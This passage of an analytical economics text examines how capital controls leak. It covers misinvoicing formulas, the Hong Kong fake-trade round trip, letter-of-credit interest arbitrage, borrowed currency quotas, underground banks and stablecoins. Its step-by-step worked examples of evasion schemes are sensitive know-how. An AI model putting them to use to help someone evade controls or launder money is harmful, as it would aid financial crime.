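Patnaik, Sen Gupta and Shah (2011), in *Determinants of Trade Misinvoicing*, turned this into two formulas. Let *i* be the country under study and *j* an industrial country that trades with it. Then

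*export misinvoicing* = *M*ⱼ − (*X*ᵢ · *c*)

*import misinvoicing* = *M*ᵢ − (*X*ⱼ · *c*)

In the first formula, *X*ᵢ is the value of exports to *j* that country *i* recorded, and *M*ⱼ is the value of the same goods in country *j*'s import records. The second formula makes the same comparison for goods travelling from *j* to *i*. The factor *c* adjusts for freight and insurance, which importing countries usually include in the value of goods and exporting countries do not. A positive result means understated exports in the first formula and overstated imports in the second, and either one suggests that money has left country *i*.

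Suppose freight and insurance add 10 per cent, so *c* is 1.1. The pumps enter the buyer's country at $220,000, and the pump-maker declared $150,000, so the first formula gives 220,000 − 165,000 = $55,000. This is more than the $50,000 that stayed abroad because the formula also adds freight to the missing part. The steel enters the crown country at $86,000, and its recorded export value is $60,000, so the second formula gives 86,000 − 66,000 = $20,000, which is the sum the importer moved.

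The method fails if both sides declare the same false value. If the pump customer had also declared $150,000, the two records would have agreed. The same happens when a multinational company sells to its own subsidiary at an artificial price, because both customs offices receive the same invoice. Opposite misstatements can also cancel out. If another importer understates a shipment of machinery by $20,000 to save duty, the crown country's import gap falls to zero, although both importers have cheated. For this reason, Patnaik and colleagues think their totals understate the gross amount moved through false invoices.

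Patnaik and colleagues applied the formulas to 53 countries, 18 industrialised and 35 developing, from 1980 to 2005. They compared each country's records only with those of industrial countries, which they considered more accurate, and expected random clerical errors to average out over millions of containers. Over the whole sample, flows through misinvoicing equalled 18 per cent of official capital flows and about 3 per cent of GDP. In the developing countries, they equalled 37.9 per cent of official flows and 7.6 per cent of GDP. These estimates depend on the researchers' interpretation of gaps between trade records as misinvoicing.

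Some of the country figures cast doubt on that reading. The estimates were 67 per cent of GDP for Hong Kong and 45.6 per cent for Singapore, although both are open financial centres where nobody needs a false invoice to move money. Both are also ports that handle enormous quantities of other countries' goods.

### Which way the index runs

To find out whether capital controls cause misinvoicing, Patnaik and colleagues compared their estimates with the Chinn-Ito index, which Menzie Chinn and Hiro Ito built from the IMF's annual reports on restrictions. Countries more open to capital flows score higher, and scores in the sample run from −1.77 to 2.54.

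Openness was associated with less export misinvoicing. In the regression table, a country that scored one point higher on the index had export understatement lower by 0.85 to 1.42 percentage points of its exports to industrial countries, depending on which other variables the regression included. The paper's text gives nearly the same effect, 0.8 to 1.3 points, for a rise of only 0.1 in the index. The table is far more plausible. Under the text's version, moving from the most closed score to the most open would cut export understatement by between 34 and 56 percentage points, when the sample average was about 3 per cent. Under the table's, the same move would cut it by about 4 to 6 points. A summary on The Leap Blog (2012) reverses the scale by describing the index as a measure of controls, with misinvoicing rising as the score rises.

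Developing countries account for almost all of this result. Among industrialised countries, openness made no measurable difference. In the sample as a whole, openness had no significant effect on overstated imports, and customs duties mattered more. Each extra percentage point of duty was associated with about 0.3 points less overstatement, presumably because an importer who inflates a bill pays duty on the inflated amount. Patnaik and colleagues suspect that the wish to move money out raises declared import values while the wish to save duty lowers them, so each effect hides the other.

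They also warn against reading the export result as simple cause and effect, because governments that open their borders to capital often improve their institutions at the same time. For example, the United States ended its main capital controls in 1974, but its estimated export understatement fell from more than 14 per cent of exports around 1980 to less than 1 per cent in 2005, so something else must explain the fall.

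### Honest gaps

A Chilean mine that ships copper to Rotterdam may not know who will use it, so it lists the Netherlands as the destination. If the copper then goes on to a factory in another country, that country records an import from Chile. Kellenberg and Levinson (2016), in *The trade data gap*, note that Chile reported $16 billion more in copper exports to the Netherlands than the Netherlands reported importing from Chile. Côte d'Ivoire reported $3.6 billion of cocoa exports to Germany over twenty years, while Germany recorded more than twice as much arriving. Nitsch points out that Ivorian exports to the Netherlands show the opposite gap, as one would expect if much of the cocoa passed through Dutch ports on its way to Germany.

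In an extreme case, Zambia's records for 2008 to 2011 showed Switzerland buying more than half of its exports, but Swiss import figures were about 6,000 times smaller. Swiss-based firms were buying Zambian copper and sending it elsewhere. Many goods traded between China and the United States pass through Hong Kong, and Nitsch cites a calculation by Kessler and Borst that counting these re-exports cuts estimates of Chinese misinvoicing to about a quarter of their original size.

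Even deliberate misreporting of trade may have nothing to do with moving capital. Madagascar exempts fertiliser, books and some cereals from import taxes, and its recorded imports of these goods far exceed what other countries recorded sending. Importers are probably labelling taxable goods as fertiliser or books. In the formula for imports, this mislabelling produces the same result as capital flight.

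Estimates of misinvoicing therefore depend heavily on how the researcher treats such cases, and Nitsch calls the results "largely a matter [of] faith". He compares two estimates for Turkey, one averaging $8.1 billion a year and the other $50 billion, though they cover different years. For Côte d'Ivoire, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether exporters had overstated or understated their sales.

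The newest large estimate has the same weakness. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia* (2026) puts the gap between the two sets of records at $1.69 trillion for 2022, about double the $824 billion of 2013. China's gaps add up to $6.96 trillion over the ten years, or 24.9 per cent of its trade. The think tank takes the absolute difference between each pair of records, according to its companion study of Europe, so gaps in opposite directions add up when they might have cancelled. If an honest exporter in Abidjan declares $100 of cocoa for the Netherlands and the cocoa lands in Germany, that shipment can create a gap of $100 with each country. Absolute differences also don't show whether money is leaving or arriving.

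The report cautions that the gaps are risk indicators and do not measure criminal proceeds, but a few pages later it describes trillions as "smuggled out, laundered, or lost to governments". *Separating Time-Varying Network Composition from Predictive Dependence under Noisy Network Measurement* (2026), a statistics paper, compares both records of trade among 18 economies from 1995 to 2020. They differed by 0.20 log points on average, or about 22 per cent, which the paper attributes to freight costs and noise. Global Financial Integrity's average for developing Asia is 20.3 per cent of trade. The two figures are calculated differently, so their closeness may be a coincidence, but a gap of about a fifth does not by itself show that false invoicing is widespread in a region.

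In *Misreporting Trade* (2016), Kellenberg and Levinson looked for a way to separate errors from deliberate misreporting in the annual trade of 126 countries from 2002 to 2012. For each pair of countries, they divided the difference between the importer's and the exporter's figures by the sum of the two. The result should be slightly above zero because the importer's figure includes freight. For many pairs it was above one third or below minus one third, meaning that one country had recorded more than twice as much trade as the other. They guess that most of these huge mismatches have innocent causes, such as typing errors, currency mistakes and goods in transit.

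Clerical errors such as misplaced decimal points should be no more common where officials take bribes, but Kellenberg and Levinson found that gaps in trade records did vary with corruption, tariffs and accounting standards, even after they allowed for distance and other ordinary costs of trade. Gaps were about 3.8 per cent smaller when the exporting country scored one standard deviation better on the auditing index, and 12.5 per cent smaller when it was one standard deviation less corrupt. They conclude that there is "smoke, but no smoking gun". People do falsify trade records all over the world, but the statistics cannot show which shipments were falsified. Kellenberg and Levinson mention capital controls as a motive, but their main results concern tariffs, taxes, auditing and corruption. Linking false invoices to capital controls requires a case in which the reward for evading the controls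 changes while the ports, tariffs and customs forms stay the same.

### The round trip through Hong Kong

China created such a case in late 2010, when it opened a yuan market in Hong Kong. Capital moves freely there, while the central bank regulates the mainland market closely, so a dollar could have two prices in yuan at once. Liu, Sheng and Wang (2020), in *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion*, worked out how a firm could profit from the difference, then looked for evidence in the trade data that firms were doing so.

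In their example, a dollar costs 6.8 yuan on the mainland and 6.9 yuan in Hong Kong. A mainland firm with, say, 6.8 million yuan tells its bank that it owes a Hong Kong supplier $1 million more than it does, buys the dollars and sends them. The supplier, an affiliate or friendly partner, sells the dollars in Hong Kong for 6.9 million yuan. The mainland firm then overstates its exports to the supplier and receives the 6.9 million yuan as payment. It has made 100,000 yuan, or about 1.5 per cent, before costs, and can repeat the process.

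At the end of this circuit, no yuan have permanently left the mainland, but mainland banks have $1 million less. If the firm prefers to hold dollars, it can stop halfway and leave them in Hong Kong, which turns the arbitrage into ordinary capital flight.

When the yuan is worth more in Hong Kong than on the mainland, the firm reverses the circuit. It brings dollars in as payment for fake exports, sells them for yuan at the better mainland price and sends the yuan out as payment for fake imports. Either way, it overstates both imports and exports. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that the gap between Chinese and Hong Kong records would widen whenever the two exchange rates moved apart in either direction.

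The yuan was mostly cheaper on the mainland than offshore from 2011 to early 2014 and mostly more expensive there from mid-2014, which allowed a good test. If the spread between the two prices drives overstated trade, such trade should have grown as the mainland price fell further below the offshore price in the first period, and as it rose further above it in the second. The monthly data showed this reversal. Tariffs cannot explain it, because governments seldom change them from month to month. Goods in transit cannot explain it either, unless the transit trade also reversed its response to the exchange rate in 2014 for some reason. When the spread widened by one standard deviation, the gap in import records grew by 34 per cent of its own standard deviation and the gap in export records by 36 per cent.

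Fake trade was especially heavy in December 2015, when the yuan was about 1 per cent (0.07 yuan per dollar) cheaper in Hong Kong than on the mainland. Liu and colleagues estimate that this spread induced about $7.2 billion of fake trade, or 15 per cent of all trade between the mainland and Hong Kong that month. Press reports at the time gave a much larger figure. Treasury & Risk's *Jump in Fake Invoicing in China* (2016) reported a $22.3 billion gap in exports alone, with China recording $1.94 of exports to Hong Kong for every dollar of imports Hong Kong recorded from China. Liu and colleagues estimate that fake trade driven by the spread made up only 27 per cent of the total gap in both directions, so treating the whole gap as fake trade of this kind would overstate it nearly fourfold.

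The $7.2 billion is an estimate from a statistical model, and nobody traced the individual invoices. The model also cannot easily separate the round trip from ordinary capital flight. People who expect a devaluation sell yuan in Hong Kong, which widens the spread, and they also overstate imports to get their savings out. AJOT's *China fake trade doubts revived as Hong Kong discrepancy widens* reported that the fake trade of 2013 had brought money into the mainland, whereas the December 2015 wave had more to do with capital leaving. Either kind counts as leakage for a government trying to keep its dollars.

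### Goods that customs cannot price

A customs officer can check the declared value of a tonne of soya beans against the day's market price, but camera lenses, gemstones and paintings have no such price. Liu and colleagues expected firms to choose goods like these for fake trade because customs is less likely to detect the fraud. To identify the goods without knowing which invoices were false, they used a long-known pattern in the digits of numbers.

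In many collections of figures, such as populations or the entries in a company's accounts, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit *d* as

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which comes to 30.1 per cent for 1, 17.6 per cent for 2 and only 4.6 per cent for 9. Growth gives a feel for the reason. Something that grows by 10 per cent a year takes more than seven years to get from 100 to 200, but only about one year to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with a 1 in front. Trade values are the product of a price and a quantity, and multiplying varied quantities together tends to produce the same pattern. People who make up numbers usually don't reproduce it.

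For each first digit from 1 to 9, the standard check squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds the nine results. Suppose 110 out of 1,000 declarations begin with a 9, when Benford's law predicts about 46. The 9s alone add (110 − 46)²/46, or about 89, to the total. If the law holds, the total exceeds 20 only about 1% of the time.

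Liu and colleagues ran the check on 2015 customs data for trade between the mainland and Hong Kong, which listed values by firm and detailed product code. They tested each of the 21 broad sections of the customs classification separately. The sections that failed included optical instruments, jewellery and precious stones, electrical equipment and works of art. Animal and vegetable products, textiles, wood and vehicles passed.

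They then returned to the monthly trade gaps. For the goods that had failed the digit test, the gap moved with the exchange-rate spread, changing sign in 2014 as the total had. For the goods that had passed, the gap had no significant relationship with the spread. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence than either alone, because odd digits could have an innocent cause, but an innocent cause would be unlikely to follow the price of the yuan in Hong Kong.

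Banks that finance trade are supposed to notice strange invoices, but like customs officers, they struggle to price such goods. Global Trade Review's *Trade misinvoicing "pervasive and rising" across Asia* explains why. Sellers often quote a single price that includes freight and insurance. Buyers of large quantities get discounts, so a low price may be genuine. The buyer and seller may also put the same product under different codes, since choosing the right code is "an art form".

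Many hard-to-price goods also appeal to evaders because they are small and valuable, which makes them cheap to transport. This matters to firms that move real goods back and forth to give their payments a customs record. *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks* studies goods that leave China and come back as imports. This round trip lets firms borrow dollars abroad and invest them in China at a higher interest rate, although capital controls forbid doing so directly. VoxChina's summary of the paper cites Lin, Xiao and Ye (2020), who found that trade in goods with a high value for their weight responded significantly more to the profit available from this kind of investment. So the lenses and jewels in the Hong Kong data may be popular partly because they are cheap to transport, as well as because they lack a reference price.

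The usual test of Benford's law can also wrongly flag honest traders. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018), in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade*, used Italian customs declarations to simulate honest traders and see when their figures followed the law. Traders with many transactions in many different products generally followed it, but those dealing in only a few products often did not, because their values varied too little. They devised corrected tests for these cases.

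Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, consider a trader who knows the law and fakes values so that the right share of them begin with each digit. Such a trader usually gets the later digits wrong. If all values are rescaled to lie between 1 and 10, genuine ones that begin with a 1 average about 1.44, because low second digits are more common too. If the trader fills in the remaining digits evenly at random, the average is 1.5. A test can detect this small difference over enough declarations. When Barabesi and colleagues tried their tests on traders whom investigators in one EU country already suspected, they flagged some whose first digits had looked normal. They recommend closer inspection in such cases and do not claim to have proved fraud.

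### Fake re-exports and the letter of credit

Some firms exploited interest rates instead of the exchange rate. *Interest Arbitrage under Capital Controls* (Hu and Yuan, 2019) uses central-bank records of payments for "entrepôt trade" in a rich coastal province of China from 2011 to 2016. In this trade, a firm buys goods abroad and resells them abroad with little or no processing. Each deal involves both an outgoing and an incoming payment, so it is well suited to disguising money movements in both directions.

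The scheme relies on a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller on a set date once the seller delivers certain documents. A mainland firm deposits 100 million yuan at its bank, which issues a letter of credit for the same amount, payable in a year, to a Hong Kong seller that the firm secretly controls. The seller hands over the documents and sells the bank's promise to a Hong Kong bank at a discount. If Hong Kong's interest rate is 3 per cent and the bank adds an eighth of a percentage point, the seller gets about 97 million yuan. A cooperating buyer then sends this money to the mainland as payment for the re-exported goods, and the firm deposits it too.

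If mainland deposits pay 5 per cent, the firm ends the year with about 106.8 million yuan after its bank has honoured the letter of credit, compared with 105 million if it had left the original 100 million on deposit. The firm can also use the second deposit to back another letter of credit, and repeat this for as long as the mainland rate exceeds the Hong Kong rate plus the bank's charge.

Hu and Yuan could not see which deals were fake, but the payments followed the pattern the scheme would produce. Renminbi came in through entrepôt trade when mainland interest rates were well above Hong Kong's, and about a year later similar sums went out to settle letters of credit. A wider interest rate gap also drew new firms into the business. The gap had its largest effect on smaller payments, which suggests that the scheme has fixed costs that small sums can cover only when the gap is wide.

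This became possible in 2009, when the Chinese government began allowing firms to settle foreign trade in yuan, city by city and province by province. Until then they had settled virtually none of it that way. By 2014 yuan payments covered almost 20 per cent of China's trade in goods. Some of that growth came from the arbitrage, and cross-border use of the yuan fell by 30 to 40 per cent from its mid-2015 peak once the gap in interest rates had closed.

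### Whether controls also deter false invoices

The Chinese studies show that controls create a motive to cheat, but controls also bring inspectors and penalties, which may discourage cheating. Lai and Hou (2023), in *Let us misinvoice more?*, examined which effect was stronger in a panel of countries from 1995 to 2017. Importers were more likely to misinvoice if their country restricted outflows, but exporters were significantly less likely to do so if their country had controls.

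This is nearly the reverse of what Patnaik and colleagues found, since in their data controls went with more misinvoicing by exporters and had no clear effect on importers. The studies cover different years, and one measures the likelihood of misinvoicing while the other measures the net amount, so both could be right. Lai and Hou also rely on the strong assumption that a country's controls do not affect misinvoicing by firms in other countries. This does not hold for the Hong Kong round trip, where the partner in Hong Kong takes part only because of the mainland's controls. A gap between two records does not show which side lied, so if the assumption fails, the method may attribute some of the exporters' misinvoicing to importers, or the reverse.

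The cross-country studies do not support a general rule about how much misinvoicing a given control will cause or, for exporters, even whether it will cause more or less. The evidence from China is narrower but more solid. Where controls keep a currency at different prices on either side of a border, and a lot of trade crosses that border, false trade rises and falls with the price gap. Bank records also suggest that some of the money ends up offshore. *A look offshore*, a study of bank accounts in offshore financial centres, finds that a country's residents hold more wealth there when misinvoicing at home is high, especially when exporters understate sales of natural resources. The pattern is strongest in poorer countries, autocracies and resource-rich countries, where officials may be unable or unwilling to stop it.

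Keynes and White wanted capital controls partly to keep trade open. Patnaik and colleagues go further than the Chinese record supports when they argue that open trade defeats the controls, and that a country that trades heavily no longer has a real choice about letting capital move. If fake trade had been cheap and unlimited, firms would have borrowed in Hong Kong and deposited on the mainland until the two interest rates were equal. But the mainland rate stayed above Hong Kong's for most of the three years from mid-2012, at times by as much as three percentage points, even while firms in Hu and Yuan's province were exploiting the difference.

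## Leakage outside the banks: split transfers, informal networks and stablecoins

Most households cannot use false invoices because they have no import or export business. The couple who wanted $50,000 for a flat near their daughter's university could instead have used other people's allowances, gone to an informal dealer or, in recent years, bought dollar stablecoins.

### Borrowed allowances

An annual quota such as China's limits how much foreign currency each person may buy, but it does not track the money. Someone with $1 million to move can therefore combine their own $50,000 allowance with those of nineteen helpers, who each send the money to the same destination. No purchase exceeds the limit, but the helpers commit an offence by moving somebody else's money for a purpose they have not declared. Sixth Tone's *Why China's Richest Worry About Moving Money Abroad* describes wealthy people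 using the quotas of friends and relatives, and sometimes of strangers who charged a small fee.

The helper's fee can be small because so many allowances go unused. China has about 1.4 billion people, so their allowances add up to some $70 trillion a year, several times the country's annual output. That total is too high to help officials limit outflows. The need to trust helpers probably limits the practice more than the quota does, because the dollars are in the helper's name until they arrive and the owner can hardly go to court if the helper keeps them.

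A bank clerk who handles one of these purchases sees nothing unusual, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares purchases by different people, perhaps at different banks. Caixin Global's *China Releases List of Violators of Forex Rules* (2017) reports that China's exchange regulator, the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, looks for groups of people who buy currency within a few days of one another and send it to the same account abroad. One offender on the regulator's list had given travel and alimony as reasons for buying. In May 2016 the regulator told banks to watch for "quota-lending", and at the start of 2017 it tightened its checks on purchases but kept the $50,000 limit.

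There is no good estimate of split transfers alone, but there is one for capital outflows recorded as travel spending, which include many of them. When a person buys dollars "for travel" and keeps them abroad, the national accounts can record the money as tourist spending. Wong (2017), in *China's Current Account*, compared China's recorded travel spending with what destination countries reported receiving, a method called mirror statistics. She also used statistical models to predict Chinese travellers' spending from the number of trips and economic conditions.

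The recorded figures for travel spending were far too high. The recorded average per traveller rose from $1,300 in 2013 to $2,300 in 2015 and $2,600 in 2016, while a private survey found averages of $1,677 in 2015 and $1,783 in 2016. The unexplained part grew when the Chinese economy slowed and when people expected the yuan to fall, times when families would normally cut back on foreign holidays. Wong concluded that money disguised as travel spending came to about 1 per cent of GDP in both 2015 and 2016, or a quarter of recorded net private outflows.

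This total includes more than borrowed quotas. Visitors to Hong Kong, for example, were using mainland bank cards to buy insurance policies that worked as dollar investments. Some of the jump in 2014 also occurred because the regulator had begun to count card transactions, which included purchases its older method missed. In 2017 Chinese statisticians moved part of the travel spending into the investment accounts. Liberty Street Economics notes that the revision was about the size of some analysts' estimates of disguised outflows, but adds that nobody can be certain those outflows were the reason for it.

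The bank Natixis later put the amount at $99 billion for 2016 and $73 billion for 2019 (The Corner, *China’s overseas tourism data hint at disguised but smaller capital flights*). The 2016 figure is a little under 1 per cent of GDP, close to Wong's. Both estimates rely on other countries' reports on Chinese tourists, so they would share any error in those reports.

The fall after 2016 fits the record of people who were caught. Exante Data's *Anatomy of capital flight in China* classifies 417 cases published by the exchange regulator, covering offences from 2006 to 2023. The median case involved $2.2 million, equal to 44 full allowances. Individuals often used other people's allowances in 2015–17, but after that most cases involved "underground banks", the usual Chinese name for informal currency dealers. These dealers account for 38 per cent of all cases.

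Published cases are a poor sample of evasion because they leave out everyone who succeeded. The regulator also takes a median of 2.7 years to publish a case, so the counts for the most recent years are too low. Still, this lag cannot easily explain why one method replaced another. More likely, the checks on borrowed quotas worked and some of the people they stopped went to the dealers.

### Dealers who settle among themselves

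Suppose, with invented figures, that the couple with the crowns pay a dealer at home 510,000 crowns. An emigrant from the same country has just given the dealer's partner abroad $50,000 to send home to the emigrant's mother. The partner uses those dollars to pay the seller of the flat. The dealer gives the mother 500,000 of the couple's crowns and keeps 10,000. Neither the crowns nor the dollars cross the border.

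Value has still crossed the border. Without the dealers, the emigrant would probably have used a bank, and the banking system would have gained $50,000. The country has fewer dollars, just as if a bank had sold them to the couple for a forbidden purpose. Officials looking for suspicious outgoing payments will miss this loss, because it consists of remittances and export earnings that never come in.

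The arrangement works best when similar amounts are moving in both directions. During a run, almost everyone wants to move money out, and the foreign partner soon uses up the emigrants' dollars. The dealers then have to raise their price or settle their debts to each other in some other way, such as a false invoice or a suitcase of cash. So informal networks that move large sums in calm times may not be able to meet demand in a panic unless they find another source of dollars.

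The Shenzhen Municipal Justice Bureau's *外汇管理合规案例*, a set of official case summaries, describes a man in the freight business on the Vietnamese border who took yuan from Chinese customers who had goods to pay for. He paid it into accounts inside China that a Vietnamese dealer controlled, and got Vietnamese dong in return. Between January 2020 and September 2023 he exchanged 104.7 million yuan this way. Payments for goods are current-account transactions, which a bank could presumably have handled, so people seem to use dealers for convenience as well as to move money that the controls would block.

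In the second case, a technology company earned dollars by selling electronics online to foreign customers. Instead of selling the dollars to a bank, it sold $16.97 million to a middleman, who paid an extra 400 to 700 yuan for every $10,000. The middleman passed the dollars off as export proceeds in a scheme that collected 245 million yuan in tax rebates. False invoicing and informal dealing reinforce each other, because a fake export looks much more convincing with a real foreign payment behind it.

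The premium in this case works out at between 0.6 and 1 per cent. If that is typical, evasion is cheap, because a saver would recover a 1 per cent charge in four months from the crown country's three-point interest gap. But the figure comes from a single criminal case, in which the buyer could cover the premium with the proceeds of a tax fraud.

Chinese officials have announced large totals for underground banking. Fortune (2015) reported that they had uncovered $125 billion that year by November, including money laundering. One network it described, traced to Zhejiang province, had moved more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). By October 2016, according to a regulator cited by Fortune (2016), the authorities had found more than 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) of illegal transactions, a little over 1 per cent of GDP. Fortune's *Chinese police reportedly bust underground banks* (2016) reported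 that in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong, police alone had found 230 billion yuan.

These sums are similar in size to Wong's estimate for travel, but they measure something different. They leave out dealers whom police did not find, and they include money from gambling, tax fraud and other crimes whose owners may not have wanted to invest abroad. They probably count the same money more than once when it passed through several accounts, and police forces have an interest in announcing large successes. The People's Bank of China's official report on money laundering, *中国反洗钱报告2024*, gives the number of cases instead of the amount of money. In 2024 police solved nearly 2,000 cases of underground banking and money laundering, and the exchange regulator pursued more than 370 cases against dealers' customers.

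It also found 65 bank branches that had failed to make proper checks in cases of underground banking, rebate fraud and cross-border gambling. Informal dealers may avoid the foreign exchange counter, but they usually need ordinary bank accounts to collect and pay out money at home. The authorities froze more than 3,000 accounts in the Zhejiang investigation. Supervisors can examine such accounts, although a transfer between two domestic accounts looks much like any other.

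Some dealers can now settle with one another without relying on a balance of customers. The Standard (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a crypto-tracing company, that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in crypto in 2025 through nearly 1,800 digital wallets, about a fifth of all the laundering the company identified. Sherwood News (2026) quotes Chainalysis as saying that inflows to these networks had grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than inflows to the large crypto exchanges. The networks only emerged during the pandemic, which makes the comparison less impressive than it sounds. Most of the money is presumably the proceeds of crime, not family savings, but the same dealers could move both.

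### Dollars without a bank account

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, that users can send to each other without a bank. A company issues a token for each dollar a customer pays in, invests most of the dollars in safe assets such as short-term US government debt, and promises to buy tokens back at the same price. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records the holder of each token only as an address, a string of characters with no name attached.

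*Foreign demand for stablecoins and the US dollar* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2026) puts the stablecoin market at around $300 billion, about 99 per cent of it in tokens tied to the dollar, mostly Tether and USD Coin. The estimates it collects suggest that people outside the United States, mainly in emerging and developing economies, hold between two thirds and three quarters of all stablecoins.

In the country whose currency is the crown, a stablecoin replaces the foreign bank account. The couple could use a phone to buy $50,000 in tokens from a neighbour, then send them to the seller of the flat or keep them. They would not need a dealer with a partner abroad or helpers with spare allowances, and no clerk would ask for an invoice.

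Stablecoins make existing leaks in capital controls cheaper and easier to use, and perhaps larger, but they do not create dollars inside the border. A resident who wants tokens still has to buy them from someone. If the seller earned the tokens by working for a foreign client, the country has lost dollars that a bank would otherwise have received. If the seller bought them abroad, the dollars to pay for them must already have leaked out some other way. Residents can pass tokens among themselves, but to hold more in total they have to divert export earnings or remittances, or get foreign currency past the controls.

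### The comparison with dollar deposits

People in countries with unstable currencies saved in dollars long before stablecoins existed, often in dollar accounts at local banks. Governments have restricted those accounts for decades, which gives economists a benchmark for stablecoins. In *Dollarisation and monetary control*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Hofmann, Mehrotra and Paulick (2026) tested whether restrictions that hold down dollar deposits also hold down stablecoins. They used data on foreign-currency deposits in more than 130 economies from 1990 to 2019, and on inflows of Tether and USD Coin into 184 countries from 2017 to 2024.

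Hofmann and colleagues first divided countries by whether residents need official approval to open a foreign-currency account at a domestic bank. In Fiji, for example, individuals have to ask the central bank. From 2000 to 2019, the median share of foreign currency in all deposits was about 5 per cent in countries that required approval and over 30 per cent in those that did not. After adjusting for income, inflation, the quality of institutions and other differences, a gap of 29 percentage points remained between countries that had required approval in every year from 2000 to 2016 and countries that never had.

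In 2022 and 2023 the median inflow was between 1 and 1.5 per cent of GDP both in countries that restricted the use of stablecoins between residents and non-residents and in countries that did not. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two groups.

The comparison is imperfect because the deposit rules concern permission to hold an account, while the stablecoin rules concern payments across the border. The deposit figure is a stock of savings, and the stablecoin figure includes every token that arrives, even if it leaves the same day. The stablecoin rules were also new, but some of the deposit rules had been in force for decades.

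A second test partly addresses this problem by measuring what happened to both kinds of dollar when the same rules changed. It covers twelve Latin American countries quarter by quarter and uses an index that gives stricter rules more weight. The table shows the change associated with a one-unit rise in the index or, in the last row, with having any rule on stablecoins. Asterisks mark results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

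| Type of restriction | Share of dollar deposits (percentage points) | Stablecoin inflows (percentage points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| All cross-border restrictions | −0.17* | −0.02 |
| Foreign exchange market | −0.90* | −0.11 |
| Payments and receipts | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Bank accounts | −1.30* | −0.02 |
| Stablecoins specifically | not tested | +0.33 |

Restrictions on accounts reduced dollar deposits most, and none of the restrictions had a measurable effect on stablecoins. Hofmann and colleagues think this is probably because capital controls mostly bind banks and other supervised firms, while people often get stablecoins from businesses outside the country's supervision or keep them in wallets that no company manages.

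The last row is weak evidence because only four of the twelve countries had rules on stablecoins. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.4 points of GDP to a rise of about 1.1. A typical country receives between 1 and 1.5 per cent of GDP, so a fall of 0.4 points would be a respectable success for a regulator, and these data cannot rule it out.

Blockchains do not record countries, which also makes it hard to work out where the tokens went. Chainalysis first identifies which addresses belong to which business, mostly crypto exchanges. It then divides each exchange's flows among countries according to where visits to its website come from. If a tenth of an exchange's visits come from Peru, Chainalysis assigns Peru a tenth of the exchange's inflows and outflows. If an exchange's total inflows and outflows are roughly equal, this method makes them look roughly equal for every country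 it serves. The researchers used gross inflows because net flows are small, but the method may be part of the reason they are small.

Reuter (2025), in *Decrypting Crypto*, used a different method to locate stablecoin flows and estimated them at 7.7 per cent of GDP for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2024. In the Chainalysis data, no Latin American country had inflows much above 4 per cent of GDP that year. The two figures may not count the same transactions, but the difference is large enough to justify caution about any country's total.

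Hofmann and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how large the inflows would have been without the rules. Governments may act because money is already moving, as Werning objected about gates, so equal inflows in both groups could mean that the rules reduced high inflows to an average level.

### Following the same pairs of countries over time

One way to reduce this problem is to look at what happens when a country's rules change. Auer, Lewrick and Paulick (2025), in *DeFiying gravity*, did so with flows of four cryptocurrencies between 184 countries from 2017 to mid-2024: Tether, USD Coin, and the two largest currencies without a fixed value, Bitcoin and Ether. At their peak in 2021 these flows came to $2.6 trillion, of which stablecoins made up $1.2 trillion. Leaving out the error term, the model is

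*F*ᵢⱼₜ = exp(*α*ᵢₜ + *γ*ⱼₜ + *η*ᵢⱼ + *β* · *C*ᵢⱼ).

*F* is the flow from country *i* to country *j* in quarter *t*. *α* stands for everything that affected the sender in that quarter, *γ* for everything that affected the receiver, and *η* for permanent features of the pair, such as distance. *C* is 1 if the two countries' controls on that route had tightened in the previous quarter, −1 if they had loosened, and 0 otherwise. A negative *β* would mean that tighter controls reduced the flow.

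A tightening of capital controls cut loans between banks in emerging economies by about 10 per cent. After a tightening, Bitcoin flows rose by about a quarter and USD Coin flows by about 5 per cent, but there was no significant effect on flows of Ether or of Tether, the largest stablecoin. Auer and colleagues see the increases as a sign that people were using crypto to get round the controls.

The contrast with bank loans is the most useful part because it shows that the controls in the sample did restrict something. A weakness of the model is that when a country tightens its rules against everybody, all of its routes change at once, and *α* or *γ* captures most of the change. The estimate of *β* therefore depends on the less common quarters in which two countries' rules combined differently across routes.

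*Patterns and Determinants of Global Cryptocurrency Flows*, a Bank of Canada paper by Friedrich and Zhao (2026), reached a different result for Tether. It compared up to 162 countries between 2020 and 2023 and found that both Bitcoin and Tether flows were larger, relative to GDP, in countries with tighter capital controls on the Chinn-Ito index. The results probably differ because the two teams asked different questions. Countries with strict controls also tend to have weaker banks and less stable currencies, which give people other reasons to want crypto, and a comparison between countries cannot remove all of these influences.

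Their Bitcoin result is also fragile. The link with capital controls was no longer significant once Friedrich and Zhao accounted for each country's data being related from year to year. The links with slow growth and with remittances remained significant. When they separated the controls by direction, most of the effect came from controls on money entering a country, which fits poorly with the idea that residents were using Bitcoin to move their savings abroad.

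Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that a history of banking crises predicted larger stablecoin inflows. Many buyers may be avoiding banks they distrust or high fees for sending money home, and would do so even without capital controls.

Individual trades provide more direct evidence. Friedrich and Zhao describe a study by Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff of two websites where people sell Bitcoin directly to one another. The three researchers searched for cases in which someone bought a precise amount of Bitcoin, to as many as eight decimal places, with one national currency, and the same amount was sold for another currency within five hours. These matches made up 11.1 per cent of trades and were most common in Latin America and Africa, including several countries that regularly use capital controls. The matches show that people used Bitcoin to move money between currencies, but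 not whether they were evading controls or just sending money to relatives.

None of these studies found that ordinary capital controls reduce crypto flows. They disagree over whether controls increase them.

### Exchanges, issuers and licences

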